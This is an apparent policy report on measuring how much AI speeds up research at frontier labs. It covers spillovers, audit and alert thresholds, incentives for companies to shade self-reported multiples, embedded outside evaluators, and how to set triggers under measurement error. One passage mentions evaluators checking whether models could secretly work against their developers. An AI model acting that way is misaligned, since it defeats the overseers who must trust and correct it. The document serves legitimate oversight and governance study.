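Ideas move between companies, so one company's progress may result largely from another's AI. Suppose one laboratory's AI discovers a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. If the laboratory publishes the method, or an employee takes it to a rival, the rival's models improve too. Automated research has then caused a real speedup at the rival, but the rival's own AI did none of that research. The test in Anthropic's policy is whether "the automation of research and/or engineering" plausibly explains a doubling, and the policy does not specify whose automation.

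Open weights spread the gains more directly, since other developers can study a released model, modify it or use it to produce training data. If followers always stay four months behind the leader and the leader doubles its pace, theirs will double four months later. An auditor who arrived after that would measure the same speedup at every company. The auditor would learn more from dated records of who first used each method, and whether a person or an AI found it, than from the scores.

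Spillovers also make rivals a poor comparison group. If AI doubles one laboratory's pace and its competitors absorb half of the extra progress, they move at 1.5x. The laboratory then looks only 1.33 times as fast as its competitors, although everyone would be at 1x without its AI. Keeping models and methods secret would make the comparison more accurate, but would also deprive outsiders of the evidence.

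### A company threshold for audits and a frontier threshold for alerts

The two measures support different government actions. With a company threshold, a regulator knows which developer to act on and can demand records, send auditors or attach conditions to further development. A frontier threshold doesn't single out a developer, but it can prompt work that the government does itself, such as strengthening the defences of public networks, preparing faster vaccine production or bringing forward talks with other countries.

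A two-part rule would trigger an audit if one company's pace rises and a national alert if the whole frontier's pace rises.

| What happens | Company's pace | Frontier's pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer catches up by copying | Fast | Normal | Audit |
| A trailing developer speeds up through AI research | Fast | Normal until it takes the lead | Audit, perhaps an alert later |
| The leader speeds up and releases its models | Fast | Fast | Audit and alert |
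| The leader speeds up and keeps its models internal | Fast, if the regulator sees internal scores | Normal in public data | Audit, but no public sign |

The first two cases look the same in the scores, and only an audit can tell them apart. This is a good reason for the company threshold to trigger an audit rather than a pause. If a developer had only copied its rivals, an audit would take some staff time, whereas a pause would punish it for competing.

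The frontier can never gain more points over a given period than the company that leads at the end of it, because that company started either level with the old record or below it. If both parts of the rule used the same multiple, baseline and period, every frontier alert would coincide with grounds for an audit and add no new information. The frontier threshold needs a lower multiple to be useful as an early warning. The acceleration of 2024 suggests that whether an alert went off would then depend on the measure. The frontier's pace nearly doubled on the ECI but rose by only 40% on METR's measure of task length, according to Epoch AI, so an alert set at 1.5x would have gone off only on the ECI.

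Auditing only the current leader is risky because the lead may change before the audit ends. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the median model holds the lead. After an alert, auditors would do better to examine every company that had led within the past year, starting with the one that had gained the most.

Both parts of the rule depend on access to unreleased models. Governments would need confidential scores for each company's best internal model, with the date when staff began to use it, and could publish the highest score without naming the company. Collecting these scores would also mean that companies gain less by delaying a release to stay below a threshold. Without such access, the rule would mostly detect other companies catching up through their public releases, and could miss a speedup inside the leading company.

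## Incentives to shade the reported number

Even a regulator who can see unreleased models would depend largely on figures the company calculates itself. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below 2x, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

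The public wording matched the central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the uncertainty, which is what a reader would most want to know about a company so close to its 2x threshold for aggregate progress. Nobody gains much by describing 1.97x as less than two unless something depends on the number. When reaching 2x triggers security projects, outside reviews or a pause, the people who make each judgment behind the estimate work for an employer that prefers a number below 2x.

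### Seven choices that move the number

A company can shade its reported speedup without lying by choosing whichever reasonable method gives the number it prefers. Most of these choices can raise the number as well as lower it.

| Choice | Tends to lower the multiple | Tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline period | Include a recent fast year | Use only slow years |
| Survey question | Ask what the extra work was worth | Ask how long the same tasks would have taken |
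| Sample | All technical staff | The heaviest AI users |
| Averaging | Median | Arithmetic mean |
| Attribution | Count only advances that staff can trace to AI | Credit AI with the whole acceleration |
| Release date | Hold a strong model until after the report | Count a model once staff start using it |
| Definition | Require the pace to last a year | Count any fast quarter |

Anthropic changed its definition a month before it reported results against the new one, and in an earlier survey it counted a missing answer as a reassuring one. Neither choice shows that Anthropic intended to shade the number, but outsiders can rarely tell whether such a choice was made honestly or because it was convenient.

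Suppose a company's best model is still unreleased and scores 33 points higher on a capability index than its best model of a year ago. The company used to gain 15 points a year, so its aggregate progress is running at 2.2x. It then makes three decisions:

| Decision | Gain this year | Pace for comparison | Aggregate speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 points | 15 points | 2.2x |
| Leave out the unreleased model, which has taken few of the tests | 30 | 15 | 2.0x |
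| Start the baseline a year later, because early scores are sparse | 30 | 17 | 1.8x |
| Credit 2 points of the gain to a large purchase of chips | 30 | 19 | 1.6x |

An expert could defend each decision. Three yes-or-no decisions give eight possible results, and only two reach 2x. A company could calculate all eight and publish one without making a false statement.

### Reasons to report a high number

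Developers also gain from appearing fast. Investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself, and researchers want to work where the tools are best. Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing when METR studied it, and told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. A company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, so either caution or salesmanship could explain that statement.

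The investor filing and the August report are consistent, since a company just below 2x may well expect to cross it soon. The staff's guess of 12x is consistent with both because it is about their own productivity. A fair comparison needs two claims about the same quantity, the same models and the same date. If a company uses a generous method to convert productivity into progress for investors and a strict one for regulators, the change of method is a better sign of shading than the gap between the numbers.

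The incentives to overstate and to understate are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different documents. The company tells investors and recruits about productivity, while the threshold report covers aggregate progress, a figure the company has reason to keep low.

### When banks measured their own risk

Banks have long reported numbers that can cost them money. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, began to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Capital is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and a bank that reports less risk can hold less of it.

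*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' trading losses exceeded their own risk estimates more often in the quarter after their capital fell. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks' models underpredicted defaults on German loans. The banks had charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

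The Basel Committee guards against this by backtesting, which compares forecasts with results. Each day a bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions, meaning days with a larger loss. Under the 1996 rule, the bank had to hold at least three times its average reported risk in capital, with that risk scaled from a one-day loss to a ten-day loss. The multiplier was 3 for up to four exceptions, rose from 3.4 at five exceptions to 3.85 at nine, and reached 4 at ten or more.

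Suppose the correct risk figure is $100 million and the bank reports $75 million. It then holds $225 million in capital instead of $300 million. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank should have about ten exceptions in a year, which would raise the multiplier to 4 and return the requirement to $300 million. The bank loses the saving but pays no fine under this rule, although supervisors can also make it fix its model. By chance, about 11% of banks that report accurately would have five or more exceptions in a year, while a bank with twice the proper rate of exceptions would avoid a higher multiplier about 44% of the time.

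Banks understated risk most when they were short of capital. Laboratories have a similar incentive near a warning threshold, so a laboratory's own figure deserves the least trust when it is just below one. The loan studies also suggest that auditors could calculate the multiple independently from the same data and compare the reported pace with the one the company uses to plan its chip purchases and product launches.

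Backtesting itself carries over less well. A bank gets a new result every trading day, but a laboratory may produce only a few leading models a year. In the worked example, the company would forecast a gain of 30 points for the next year when its true pace is 33. Each score has an error of 2 points, so measurement error alone could explain the 3-point miss. No later score could expose the choices of baseline and attribution, because they change only what the gain is compared with.

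### A company that set a 2x target

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. He chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure, meaning finished pieces of work that the company had accepted into its code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x. The same records give several other multiples of developer output:

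| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, the target itself | 2.31x |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09x |
| Estimated gain within each developer from AI use | 1.72x |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46x |

The last figure is He and colleagues' main estimate. The reported number can fall from 2.31x to 1.46x without anyone shading it, because the two figures measure different things.

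A public target gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so the researchers checked for this. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose when each developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers treat this as evidence against gaming and as strong evidence that AI use raised output. They do not claim to know the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to adopt AI. They also do not claim to know how much the added code was worth. They regard the gain as an upper bound because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

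The larger pull requests are weaker evidence than they look, because adding lines with AI takes almost no effort. Still, the case doesn't support the idea that every target produces fake numbers. It also concerns a number that staff wanted to raise, whereas a laboratory near a threshold would want to keep its number down.

A regulator who saw only the targeted output figure would also have missed a decline in human oversight. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes at a higher rate, so there was no sudden drop in quality.

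### Fixed methods and data for auditors

A company can give up its freedom over most of the seven choices by publishing its formula, baseline and list of tests before it knows the result. Methods go out of date, especially when models reach the maximum score on a test. When that happens, the company could report results from the old and new methods side by side for a year, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new method for a change in the pace of research. If the company also had to publish the range of results that other reasonable choices give, it would report 1.6x to 2.2x in the worked example.

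A common method of measurement would also help, because no company could then choose an easier one. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold, its competitors come under pressure to match it.

Fixed methods do little good if nobody can check the inputs. METR got broad access for its study of Anthropic, but the public saw much less. Lorica reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's extensive redactions, arguing that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding scores and dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could share sensitive figures only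 with a select group, such as outside auditors. Having two auditors work separately from the same raw data would make the result easier to trust without revealing any methods.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

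Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

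The arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares this to the inspectors that regulators station in the largest banks. That comparison is generous, because banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors.

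OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of the company's alignment tests. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time.

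The terms of publication vary as much as the access does. The first row of the table describes *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October.

| Work | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | Could block the review or redact any part; redacted nothing |
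| METR's November study of Anthropic's speedup | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Cannot block publication; may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | May request redaction of confidential evidence; must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
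| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has therefore largely kept its promise in METR's case, while OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Its fivefold self-improvement threshold is one of those commitments, so OpenAI could shade the multiple it reports without the four embedded teams noticing. The METR team at Anthropic is better placed to notice shading, though the exemption for architecture could still hide part of what caused a speedup.

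### Protecting staff and making honesty affordable

If a company calculated eight speedup multiples and published the lowest, its employees are the people most likely to know. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an auditor will learn little from interviewing employees who fear losing their jobs over it. Employees need a legal right to show the auditor any calculation behind a threshold report, including drafts that the company rejected.

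California's SB-53 protects some whistleblowers and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would cover most of the choices in the worked example. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, probably far less than a leading laboratory would lose by pausing for a few days.

A company has a financial reason to report honestly only if crossing the threshold costs less than the penalty for shading the number multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 20% and crossing leads to an audit that costs the company $2 million, the penalty must exceed $10 million. If crossing leads to a pause that costs $500 million, the penalty at the same odds must exceed $2.5 billion, or 2,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

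A self-reported multiple should therefore lead only to mild duties, such as reporting to the government or undergoing an audit. Davidson's pause at 2x algorithmic progress would work better if it depended on the auditor's measurement, because the laboratory could not avoid the pause just by reporting a lower number.

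## Setting the number when the measurement is uncertain

Even an impartial auditor will sometimes measure 2x at a laboratory whose true speedup is 3x. A rule therefore needs two numbers: the speedup that is dangerous, and the measured speedup, or *reading*, at which somebody has to act. Davidson sets the danger line at 3x and the pause at a reading of 2x. Most other published thresholds give only one number, with no indication of which of the two it is. From here on, multiples refer to algorithmic progress unless otherwise stated.

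Inspectors of manufactured goods make the same distinction. The guide JCGM 106 (2012), published by OIML, an intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology, separates the limit on an item's true value from the limit on its measured value. The gap between the two limits determines how often an inspector passes a bad item or rejects a good one. The guide treats the choice of both limits as a business or policy decision, because it depends on the consequences of each mistake.

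### A simple model of the error

Suppose each reading is the true speedup multiplied by a random error:

reading = true speedup × e^(σz)

Here z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ describes how widely readings scatter. With σ = 0.35, about 95% of readings fall between half and twice the true speedup. This value of σ is plausible for today's methods. METR said that neither 1.3x nor 3x aggregate progress at Anthropic would have surprised its team. If those figures mark a 90% range, and algorithms supply half of aggregate progress, the range for algorithmic progress is 1.6x to 5x, which implies a σ of about 0.35.

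The table shows how often a single reading would reach each trigger.

| Trigger | True 1x | True 1.5x | True 2x | True 3x | True 5x | True 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 12% | 50% | 79% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1.7x | 6% | 36% | 68% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2x | 2% | 21% | 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3x | under 1% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5x | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 7% | 50% | 98% |
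| 10x | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 50% |

A trigger set at the danger level misses the danger half the time. To detect a dangerous speedup D with 95% probability, the trigger has to be

trigger = D × e^(−1.645σ)

For a danger level of 3x, the warning threshold would be about 1.7x, which is low enough to cause false alarms. A laboratory with a true speedup of 1.2x would measure 1.7x or more in about 16% of readings. If it took four independent readings a year, this would happen at least once in about half of all years. Real readings aren't fully independent, because a mistake in the baseline affects all of them. If the error were the same every quarter, the yearly chance of a false alarm would stay at 16%.

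The right trigger therefore depends on how good the measurement is:

| σ | 95% of readings are within a factor of | Trigger that detects a true 3x 95% of the time | False alarms at a true 1.2x, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.3 | 2.3x | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2x | 2% |
| 0.35 | 2 | 1.7x | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.3x | 43% |

Davidson's 2x alert for a 3x danger fits a σ of about 0.25. He did not derive this margin from σ, but a laboratory's measurements would have to be about that precise for it to work as intended.

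An alarm's credibility also depends on how common dangerous speedups are. Suppose one laboratory in ten has a true speedup of 3x and the others have 1.2x. Only about 40% of alarms would then come from a laboratory at 3x if the trigger were set at 1.7x, compared with 93% if it were set at 3x. An alarm at the lower trigger could justify an investigation, but hardly a shutdown.

Published thresholds rarely come with an error estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the number in Anthropic's former upper threshold for AI research as fairly precise, but criticises the company for not saying how it would measure it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same result. A regulator could test this by giving three teams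 the same data. The spread of their answers would give only a rough minimum for σ, because it would not reveal a mistake that all three teams made.

### From a tolerable risk to a trigger

One way to decide between 95% and alternatives such as 80% or 99% is to start from the harm that society is willing to risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company or regulator would first state a tolerable probability of a given harm, then model the paths that lead to it, and then work out which AI capabilities would push the risk above the limit. Other industries already state such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

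As an invented example, suppose a government tolerates a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophe from one laboratory. Using a risk model, it estimates the chance at 2% if the laboratory spends a year at 3x without extra protection, and close to zero if the government notices and acts. The government can then accept missing a true 3x speedup one time in 20, which gives the 1.7x trigger. If the 2% estimate were 10% instead, the government could accept missing only one in 100, and the trigger would fall to 1.3x. If it were 0.2%, the government could accept missing half, and the trigger could be 3x.

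No one can currently estimate those probabilities with confidence. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model how automated AI research could lead to harm, because nothing like it has happened before, so they built their common floor from the companies' existing rules. Koessler and colleagues also think risk estimates are too unreliable to determine thresholds on their own, but want them to inform the choice. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the trigger have to say whether they disagree about the danger, the measurement or the acceptable risk.

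### Correcting for bias

A consistent bias is easy to correct if its size is known. If readings are 20% too low on average, multiplying the trigger by 0.8 keeps the error rates the same, so 1.7x becomes about 1.35x. Without the correction, the chance of detecting a true speedup of 3x would fall from 95% to 84%. If readings are 25% too high, the trigger should rise to 2.1x. Otherwise, a laboratory with a true speedup of 1.2x would set it off 36% of the time.

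An unusually slow baseline inflates the measured speedup, while a company that wants to stay below a threshold may understate it. If the size of such a bias is unknown, σ should include that uncertainty. A bias with a log standard deviation of 0.2 raises σ from 0.35 to 0.40 and lowers the trigger to about 1.55x.

Averaging over a long period also makes readings too low when the pace is rising. With the steady rise from 1x to 3x described earlier, Davidson's 18-month average would be a third too low, so his rule would detect the true 3x only half the time. Correcting for this would require lowering the trigger to about 1.1x, which a laboratory at its normal pace would reach more than a third of the time. Shortening the measurement window is a better remedy, even though it makes single readings noisier.

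### 1.5x as a reason to measure

The thresholds in use are Anthropic's 2x and OpenAI's 5x. If algorithms account for half of overall AI progress, these are equivalent to speedups in algorithmic progress of about 3x and 9x. Of the three candidates, 3x and 10x are therefore close to existing rules, while 1.5x is lower than either existing rule.

The main advantage of a 1.5x trigger is early warning. In most gradual scenarios, the measured speedup would reach 1.5x before the true speedup reached 3x, and if the laboratory jumped straight to 3x, the trigger would still detect it 98% of the time. Any higher trigger would leave too little time to build protections that take years.

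A 1.5x speedup is too low to be a sensible danger level. To detect a true 1.5x with 95% probability, the trigger would have to be 0.84x, which is slower than normal progress. A laboratory that had not sped up at all would still measure at least 1.5x about one time in eight. At equal shares, a real 1.5x would add only about three months of aggregate progress a year, less than the 2024 acceleration added.

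A reading of 1.5x could justify measuring more often, reporting confidentially to a government, and preserving old models and training methods. If comparisons of old and new training methods reduced σ to 0.25, a laboratory working at its normal pace would set off the 1.5x trigger only about 5% of the time.

### 3x as a danger level

At 3x, ordinary explanations become harder to believe, and the speedup is large enough to matter to everyone else. Davidson adds that rivals can roughly observe how much computing power a laboratory has, so they can usually rule out that it is racing ahead. They cannot observe its algorithms, so fast software progress would remove this check, which now discourages companies from rushing.

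One objection to 3x is that nobody has derived it from a model of harm. Another is that, depending on the takeoff model, a laboratory might reach 3x too late for most safety practices, or might never reach it.

These objections are stronger against using 3x as the only alarm than against using it as a line that a laboratory shouldn't cross without protections. A confirmed 3x could justify a pause until strong protections are in place, and by the earlier calculation a regulator would have to act on a reading well below 3x. Davidson also suggests that a laboratory at this stage should use more than twice as much of its internal AI computing on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) as on improving capabilities, though he calls the exact ratio somewhat arbitrary. Measures this demanding require an estimate by outsiders with access to unreleased models, and evidence that AI plausibly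 caused the speedup.

### 10x as an emergency stop

A reading of 10x would be hard to dismiss as noise. A laboratory with a true speedup of 5x would produce a reading that high only 2% of the time, and even with σ = 0.5, a laboratory at 3x would do so less than 1% of the time. Of the three numbers, 10x may also be the easiest to write into law, since sceptics would not have to concede anything by agreeing to it.

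A 10x threshold is far too late as a warning. Davidson wants laboratories to measure their software progress every two months, and at 10x, two months would bring 20 months of normal progress. An audit as long as METR's eleven weeks would allow almost two extra years of progress. With the trigger set at 10x, a single measurement would also miss a true 10x speedup half the time. Detecting it with 95% probability requires a trigger of about 5.6x. A trigger set at OpenAI's fivefold pace, which converts to about 9x, would detect it only 62% of the time.

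Only a response that everybody has agreed on beforehand is fast enough, such as stopping the largest training runs and then investigating. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing incident procedures with data centre operators for such a pause. The measurement can be crude, but it has to be frequent and cover internal models.

### When two methods have to agree

In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommends tracking software progress, AI's research ability and staff productivity. A rule can combine such evidence in several ways, and requiring two methods to agree seems an obvious way to prevent false alarms. The table assumes two independent readings, each with σ = 0.35, and every trigger is set to detect a true 3x speedup with 95% probability.

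| Rule | Trigger | False alarms at a true 1.2x | Chance of detecting 3x if one reading comes out at half its proper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method only | 1.7x | 16% | 36% |
| Both readings must reach the trigger | 1.5x | 6% | 48% |
| Either reading is enough | 2.3x | 6% | 80% |
| The geometric mean of both must reach it | 2x | 2% | 60% |

If both readings are reported honestly, averaging them works best. It lowers σ to about 0.25, which makes Davidson's 2x the right trigger for a danger level of 3x. If the company supplies the readings, requiring both to reach the trigger is a poor choice, because the company can avoid the alarm by understating only one. A rule that lets either reading set off the alarm is much harder to evade, because the company would have to understate both.

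Averaging helps less if the methods share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average produces false alarms 8% of the time instead of 2%. Two benchmark indexes that both favour coding would have highly correlated errors, and so would two surveys of the same staff. It would be better to pair a benchmark index with a comparison of old and new training methods, although uncertainty about the baseline would still affect both.

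The methods must also measure the same quantity. Anthropic converts a 4x gain in researcher productivity into 1.5x algorithmic progress, while Redwood Research converts it into 2.1x. A 2x trigger falls between these results, so productivity data may be more useful as evidence of what caused a speedup than for measuring the speedup itself. A rule could require two estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress, then a trial that withholds the newest model from some teams to check whether AI is responsible.

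### A ladder of triggers

No single number suits every action, so several proposals set more than one threshold. According to Koessler and colleagues, many industries treat risk above one level as unacceptable and require operators to reduce risk above a second, lower level as far as is reasonably practicable. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "Yellow Line" for AI capabilities, below the "Red Line" of extreme danger. Crossing the Yellow Line would call for stricter safety checks.

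Workplace safety provides a more detailed model. *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability* (Leidel, Busch and Crouse, 1975) explains proposed US rules for about 400 chemicals, which set an "action level" at half the permitted exposure. If a worker's measured exposure was between the action level and the limit, the employer had to measure it at least every two months. Above the limit, the employer had to measure monthly, reduce the exposure and notify the worker in writing within five days. The action level was set below the limit because exposure varied from day to day, so one reading below the limit was weak evidence about exposure on unmeasured days.

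Two details of those rules would suit AI research. The required accuracy rose with the stakes, from within 50% for readings below the action level to within 25% for readings above the limit. The employer also had to start measuring regularly after one high reading, but could stop only after two consecutive low ones.

The next table applies the same idea to algorithmic progress, with 3x as the danger level. It assumes company readings have a σ of 0.35 and auditors reach 0.25 by averaging two independent methods. The percentages are the chances of reaching each step in one round of measurement.

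| Reading | Duty | True 1.2x | True 2x | True 3x | True 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x, company | Measure every two months, report to the government, keep old models | 26% | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2x, company | Outside audit | 7% | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| 2x, confirmed by auditors | Pause unless strong protections are in place | under 1% | 25% | 83% | over 99% |
| 5x, company | Stop the largest training runs during the audit | under 1% | under 1% | 7% | 98% |

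The audit and the pause can both use a threshold of 2x because the pause depends on a better measurement. An audit threshold of 1.7x would miss fewer dangerous cases, but a company at 3x that was missed at 2x would be measured again two months later. If the errors were independent, there would be an over 98% chance that at least one of the two readings triggered an audit. During the two-month delay, the company would make four extra months of algorithmic progress.

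More steps would add little, because a laboratory can't reliably tell 1.5x from 1.7x. If those levels carried separate duties, which ones applied would depend mostly on luck. Everyone should agree on the steps before the measurements begin, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends for capability thresholds in general. All the steps also need the same fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

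On METR's figures, this ladder would already require Anthropic to pause or show that it has strong protections. METR's 1.9x aggregate progress converts to about 2.8x algorithmic progress at equal shares, or 2.2x when compared with the estimated pace without AI. Yet METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The 3x danger level may be too low, or the benchmarks may overstate the speedup in ordinary research. In such cases, a regulator could let the auditor lift the pause for a fixed period, provided the auditor publishes its reasons. The threshold would then inform the decision without determining it, as Koessler and colleagues advise, but the company could not waive the pause on its own.
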